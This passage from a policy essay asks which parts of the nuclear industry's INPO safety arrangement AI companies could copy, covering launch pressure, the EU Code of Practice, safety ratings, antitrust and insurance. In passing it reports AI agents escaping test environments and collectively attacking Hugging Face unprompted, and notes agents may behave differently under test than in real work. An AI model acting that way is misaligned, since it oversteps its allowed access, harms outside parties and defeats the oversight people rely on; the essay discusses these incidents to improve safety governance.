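In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

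Anthropic has since faced similar criticism. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

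Resignations are weak evidence by themselves. The people who stay may disagree with those who leave, and a company that hires many people worried about safety will have more resignations over it than one that hires none. A resignation is more useful as evidence when the person leaving makes a claim that others can check, as Leike did about computing power.

There is clearer evidence of launch pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching without one. This was in effect peer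 pressure, but the researchers had not inspected anything.

Little is public about whether any of these companies tie pay to safety. Many employees own shares, so they profit when the company grows, and a delayed launch could cost them money. However, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't show that investors reward caution, particularly since they may have thought a short delay would cost little.

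Where a company moves its staff is better evidence of its priorities than what its leaders say. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that, at Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety" that had been in the company from the start. In Schein's terms, this is an espoused value. By Nolan's account, the company has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Whether these people are still there in a year or quietly return to their old teams before the next launch will be good evidence of the company's priorities.

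Both companies have bodies that are supposed to resist commercial pressure. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees changes to the framework. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can delay or stop a release, according to *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). A former employee quoted there doubted that the trust "has any meaningful power". That doubt will remain until the public learns that the trust has opposed something managers want.

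### What Europe means by a "healthy risk culture"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is probably the closest official counterpart to INPO's list. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, they promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The Code gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

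| Indicator in the Code | Nearest INPO trait |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Leadership accountability |
| People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Respectful work environment |
| Risk staff have suitable incentives and enough independence | Leadership accountability |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to | Environment for raising concerns |
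| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Problem identification and resolution |
| The company reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy | Environment for raising concerns |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks | Environment for raising concerns |

The Code covers speaking up well, in at least three of its seven indicators, but it addresses complacency less well. None of the indicators resembles a questioning attitude, which the NRC's 2010 workshop also missed at first. A company could satisfy all seven even if its staff never questioned their belief that a test was cut off from the internet. The Code's word "balanced" is also weaker than INPO's "overriding priority". Other parts of the Code do call for safety margins and for a decision on whether risks are acceptable before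 a company proceeds.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about culture. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

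OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary of how it follows this chapter, does not mention risk culture or the protection of staff who speak up. This doesn't show that the company neglects either, since it has a separate whistleblowing policy, but outsiders can't use the summary to check whether it is keeping this promise. The most useful evidence would be the results of the anonymous surveys, but no signatory appears to have published any.

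### What the independent ratings cover

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade the leading AI developers on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the developers on how mature their risk management is.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
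| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Z.ai | D | – |
| DeepSeek | D | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, but no company does well in either. Both ratings predate every incident described above, so a grade for 2025 is weak evidence of how OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026 or how thoroughly Anthropic checked its partner's tests.

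Companies score better on both ratings if they disclose more, because the raters work mainly from published documents and companies' answers to questions. The Future of Life Institute considers whistleblowing policies and past cases, and SaferAI includes culture in its scoring, but neither surveys a representative sample of employees or watches them work. A company with careful staff and poor paperwork would therefore score badly. INPO reduces this problem at nuclear plants by visiting them rather than relying only on their written policies.

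Measuring culture directly would not be especially difficult, as the 2010 survey of US nuclear plants showed. METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff about how much AI speeds up their work. An evaluator with that access could also ask staff when they last stopped something because it looked wrong.

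## Which parts of the nuclear arrangement could the AI industry copy?

AI companies could already share reports of near misses, agree on good practice, and let outsiders assess their safety cultures. They would probably need a law before they could make membership of a safety body compulsory, share the cost of accidents, or safely agree to slow down together. Some parts of the nuclear arrangement don't transfer, because researchers are still discovering how AI models fail.

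Simpson and colleagues examined voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power, and drew four lessons for AI from each industry. They found that groups of companies were key to making both industries safer, and argued that AI companies have the expertise and resources to do similar work. They addressed five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators, so they don't seem to expect companies to manage alone. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), mandatory reporting of safety incidents also helps keep flying safe.

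INPO's history suggests five conditions for a body like it: its members suffer from one another's accidents, fear a regulator, stand to lose money, can judge one another's work, and can speak frankly in private. AI companies meet each condition only partly.

### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

Nuclear operators founded INPO because they thought an accident at one plant could close them all. This argument doesn't persuade everyone, even in the nuclear industry. Camacho (2026) reported in *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* that nine companies were taking part in a government pilot programme for new reactors, but only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs founded many of the new reactor companies.

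AI companies share a fate to some extent. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its new model Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A catastrophe would presumably bring much harsher measures against every developer.

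A smaller accident at one company might help its rivals, though. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and a customer who lost confidence in the company could switch to another model the same day. So AI companies have a strong reason to want to avoid a catastrophe anywhere in the industry, but less reason to help a rival fix the small failures that might lead to one.

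### Is there a regulator to fear?

INPO's members listened to it partly because the NRC could shut down their plants. No US agency licenses AI models. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet them. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had made little progress. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, though he also promised an AI task force and an "AI czar".

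A new law might still leave the regulator weak. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would require a government centre, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. This reverses INPO's burden of proof, since an unfinished evaluation would count in favour of release.

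The export controls on Fable 5 suggest that the government can stop a model when it wants to. But a nuclear operator knows roughly what will get its plant shut down, because the NRC publishes its rules. An AI company that can't predict what will trigger a ban learns little about which habits to change. For now, the European Commission, which can enforce the AI Act, is probably the closest thing AI companies have to an NRC.

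### Who would pay?

Liability law works badly for accidents that cost more than a company owns. Suppose an AI accident would cause $500 billion of damage, and the company responsible could pay at most $100 billion. A precaution that halved the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would save the public $250 million a year on average (0.0005 × $500 billion), but would save the company only $50 million. The company would have no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on the precaution, even though it would be worth the money.

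Nuclear law deals with part of this problem by making every operator pay towards an accident at any plant. Together, operators could owe at most about $15 billion after one accident (95 reactors at $158 million each), which would cover 3 per cent of the damage in the example. A similar scheme for AI would give companies a reason to watch one another. But the United States has only about five frontier developers, so each would owe a large share, and if one went bankrupt there would be a large shortfall.

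Insurers also inspect nuclear plants and use what they find when they set premiums. Reddy lists several things they would need before they could do this for AI:

- Reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited how they could fail, whereas AI models change quickly and fail in ways that nobody understands well.
- Insurers had past nuclear incidents to learn from, but AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.
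- A radioactive leak leads back to a plant. If somebody used a model's advice to make a biological weapon, several other steps would come between the model and the harm, and a court might not hold the developer responsible.
- Governments would have to cover the very largest losses, as private insurers could not.

These are good reasons to doubt that insurers could price catastrophic AI risk soon, but insurers could still insist on basic precautions. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, then made progress in the past several years, mainly by getting them to adopt old practices such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a company that hadn't checked whether its test environments were really cut off from the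 internet.

### Could rivals judge one another?

An engineer from one reactor can inspect another and notice what its staff no longer see. AI researchers could probably do the same, because the leading companies use similar methods and hire from one another. But a researcher who spent two weeks in a competitor's offices might learn which experiments had worked. That knowledge could be worth a great deal, whereas US nuclear operators had few secrets of this kind.

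Neutral assessors avoid much of the problem, and METR already does some of this work. Deciding what they should look for is harder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls an audit before release a "moving target" because capabilities change so fast. Experts also disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations article, says that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

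Both problems are smaller when assessing culture than when assessing models. An assessor doesn't need to know a company's training methods to ask its staff whether anyone has been thanked for stopping a run, or to check whether executives heard about the last failed safety test.

The article also argues that AI companies should pay for shared testing tools but not for work on the standards that define "safe", because no company's money should influence those standards. INPO doesn't follow this rule, since its members fund it and help write its standards. This arrangement has worked tolerably well in an industry where every member wants strict standards for the others. AI companies may be more tempted to support standards that suit their own models.

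### Would anyone speak frankly?

People answer INPO's evaluators frankly because members keep the reports private. Lawyers at an AI company might advise against answering as frankly, since California and groups of customers are already suing developers and could demand records of what one company told another.

Secrecy would also harm the public more than it does in nuclear power. The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant, so it doesn't depend on INPO to find out what happens there. Most AI companies have no resident inspector, and a confidential report might be the only independent record of a serious weakness. A reasonable compromise might be to keep individual accounts private and publish the main conclusions, as METR did after Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

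### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. It now runs a research fund and a programme for sharing information, and has groups working on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear threats, security and companies' safety frameworks. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the nuclear group tries to agree on how people might misuse AI to cause radiological harm, how to test models for this and how to prevent it.

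Thomas says the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. But INPO has none of these either. The more useful comparison is with what INPO does to its members:

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US nuclear operator | The main US developers except xAI, as of April 2026 |
| Shared information | Events and lessons from all plants | Threats, evaluations and safety methods |
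| Visits to members | About every two years | None among its listed activities |
| Grades | From 1 to 5 | None among its listed activities |
| Pressure on a weak member | Letters to its chief executive and board, and possible suspension | None among its listed activities |
| Who else sees the results | The operators' insurer | No equivalent |

The Forum helps companies that want to learn, but INPO also confronts companies that don't, as it did at Peach Bottom. That is the harder part for the AI industry to copy. The Forum's members could start by each agreeing to one assessment, which wouldn't require a law, but a company that disliked its result could leave. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have to explain why to its insurer and the NRC.

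### Most proposals copy finance instead

The main proposals of 2026 for an AI safety body follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Unlike INPO, FINRA is backed by law. Brokers must belong, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overrule it. Google proposed a similar body in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in July.

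Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had suggested the idea in April, worked out a design that differs from INPO in several ways:

- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, unlike at INPO.
- Permanent staff would examine training and internal use as well as released models.
- Providers of computing power would pay for the body, so no AI developer could threaten to cut its budget.
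- Each company would appoint safety officers, who could need a licence from the body. They would form a committee with a direct line to its board.

Of these ideas, personal licensing has the most to do with culture. Reactor operators hold a personal licence from the NRC, which they could lose by going along with an unsafe order. An AI safety officer who needed a personal licence to sign off on evaluations would have a similar reason to refuse such an order, and could take the licence to another employer.

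Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that industry bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Thomas partly agrees, since the design lets a government agency write rules and punish companies if the industry body fails to. A body like this would have more power than INPO had over the owner of Peach Bottom, but people might speak less freely to it because it could fine their employer.

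### May competitors cooperate on safety?

US courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit supply as illegal, and judge most other cooperation by its effects. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

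Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later described their request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

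The critics have a point that a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits. Their objection applies much less to an INPO for AI, because little of what INPO does involves agreeing to produce less. Customers would lose nothing if AI companies told one another how a model had escaped from a test. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the dispute about a waiver suggests.

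The antitrust position is less clear when an industry body urges one company to stop or delay its work, as INPO has done in persuading individual companies to shut plants. If a team that included Google's engineers advised OpenAI to postpone a model, OpenAI's customers might reasonably wonder about the team's motives. Neutral assessors or government sponsorship would reduce this risk. Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows some industry agreements in the national interest, to set up a voluntary body exempt from antitrust liability.

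### Why a safety culture may be hard to build in AI

Even a well-designed industry body would still have to change how people at AI companies think. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, explains why this could be difficult in *Safety culture for AI is important*, a summary of a longer paper. People take risks more seriously when they see failures or could be hurt themselves, but the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future, and mostly threaten others. People in AI also disagree about what the risks are.

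Manheim adds that safety cultures usually grow around routines. A reactor crew practises emergencies on a simulator and works through checklists, so caution becomes a habit. Most AI risks are hard to put on a checklist. AI companies also took their norms from universities and start-ups. University researchers value openness, but few think about the harm their work could do, and start-ups want to "move fast and break things". The companies haven't been hiring people who care about safety culture, and cultures are hard to change once established.

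A reader who commented on *Safety culture for AI is important* was more pessimistic, saying that industries seem to adopt a safety culture only after people have died. The reader also noted that Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened after the nuclear industry had supposedly learned from Three Mile Island. This is weak evidence against the American reforms, because neither plant was American. The first observation fits INPO quite well, although the accident that led its founders to act was frightening but killed nobody.

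Events have weakened some of Manheim's reasons. The failures of 2026 happened to the companies' own systems, so their staff no longer have to imagine them. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to slow automated AI development, which suggests that at least some of them agree about the danger. Manheim also wrote that nuclear plants stop everything when there is a safety problem, whereas AI companies put profit first. But the Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept running for years despite a safety problem, and OpenAI has since stopped training its most capable models after an escape.

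The point about inherited norms is stronger, but the nuclear industry had a similar problem. Before Three Mile Island, many utilities ran reactors much as they ran coal plants. Rees describes how INPO helped to replace those habits with stricter ones, partly by hiring people from the navy's nuclear programme. So an industry can change the norms it started with, but this change took years, and AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the nuclear navy to hire from.

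Routines seem the easiest of these gaps to fill. Manheim suggests *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, and regular attempts to identify future risks. A company could also rehearse its response to an AI system escaping, as a reactor crew rehearses a loss of cooling. Once a month, without warning, somebody would trigger a realistic alarm and record how long the staff took to halt the run and whom they called first. Manheim warns that audits work best where people already care about safety. Where they don't, an audit can at least make that known to everyone.

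### There is no cold shutdown for a model

A reactor crew that doesn't understand what is happening can stop the reaction and keep the fuel cool. Designers also work from a *design basis*, a defined set of accidents that the plant must withstand. INPO can tell people to stop when unsure because they usually know what a safe condition is.

Stopping a training run is in one respect easier than shutting down a reactor, because a computer has no decay heat. But stopping the run doesn't undo anything an agent has already done on other people's computers, and the model still has whatever it learned when the run resumes. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies.

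AI also has no settled design basis, meaning an agreed list of the events a system must withstand. The nuclear industry's list has been wrong, most obviously about the height of the tsunami at Fukushima, but engineers can calculate how much heat a core will give off a week after shutdown. Nobody can calculate what a new AI model will do in a situation its developers haven't tested, so a model can pass every test and still surprise them. This makes a questioning attitude more valuable in AI than at a reactor, and a safety case harder to trust.

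### A race, at home and abroad

When INPO began, a nuclear plant that shut down for a week rarely lost customers to a neighboring plant, whereas AI companies compete directly. Thomas writes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in keeping such commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Competition makes the same traits harder for AI companies to maintain. When a nuclear supervisor accepts a nine-hour delay, as INPO asks, her company loses money but not its place in the industry, whereas an AI company could lose both. RAND, a research organisation that compared seven US security regimes, including the nuclear one, cites competitive pressure as a reason to question whether self-regulation is adequate. It also warns that overly strict security requirements could keep out small companies.

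A US body also couldn't bind Chinese developers. Thomas would require foreign models to meet the body's standards before companies could offer them in the United States, but would not let foreign companies vote on the rules or take part in sensitive tests. The nuclear precedent is a little more hopeful, because Soviet and Western operators founded WANO together in 1989, while their governments were still rivals. But they had all recently seen the Chernobyl accident, and their reactors were not competing for the same customers.

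### When the workers are AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work at AI companies, and INPO's traits may not apply to them. INPO relies on people who want their colleagues' respect, worry about their careers and remember what happened to the last person who spoke up. Nobody knows how much anything similar influences an agent.

Agents can also misbehave together. At OpenAI, hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

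INPO expects staff to learn from how leaders respond to a mistake. A crew that sees a colleague corrected for skipping a check will probably be more careful. AI agents may not react the same way, so a company would have to test whether telling them about one another's mistakes prevents those mistakes or spreads them. It also shouldn't assume that careful employees will produce careful agents.

At a reactor, a second worker who checks a valve brings separate eyes and experience, but a second AI agent built on the same model may share the first one's blind spots, like the two gauges that agreed because they had the same connection to the pipework. A company that wants an independent check would need a different model, a simple automatic test or a person.

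AI agents are in one way easier to assess than people. A company can record everything an agent does. It can also put the agent in the same situation hundreds of times, which no assessor could do with a night shift. If an agent skips a required check in 2 per cent of cases, 300 trials have a 99.8 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). The result is reliable only if agents behave the same way in tests as in real work, which they may not.

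Accountability has to stay with people, because an AI agent can't answer to a board of directors or lose a licence. INPO would therefore hold responsible whoever decided what the agents could access and who would monitor them.

### What could transfer, and when

| Part of the nuclear arrangement | Could AI companies copy it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shared list of traits with practical examples | Now | It needs only agreement, and the incidents of 2026 supply examples |
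| Exchange of near misses | Now | The Frontier Model Forum already shares information |
| Culture surveys and outside visits | Now, with neutral assessors | Rivals could learn too many secrets |
| Grades reported to each company's board | Now, but weakly | A company with a bad grade could leave |
| Compulsory membership and binding standards | After a law | The companies can't bind a rival that refuses to join |
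| Joint decisions to slow down | After a law or official approval | Customers are already suing over an alleged agreement |
| Shared liability for accidents | After a law | No company would volunteer to pay for its rivals |
| Insurance priced by catastrophic risk | Not yet | There is no record from which to estimate the risk |
| A settled design basis and a known safe state | No | Researchers are still discovering how models fail |
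| Traits applied directly to AI agents | Not as written | INPO wrote them for people |

AI companies could start small by telling each other about any case in which a model under test reached a system it wasn't supposed to, including how it got there and how long it took anyone to notice. They wouldn't have to reveal how they trained the model or when they planned to release it, so the report would give rivals little commercial advantage and shouldn't raise much of an antitrust problem. Other companies could then check their own test environments for the same fault that day.
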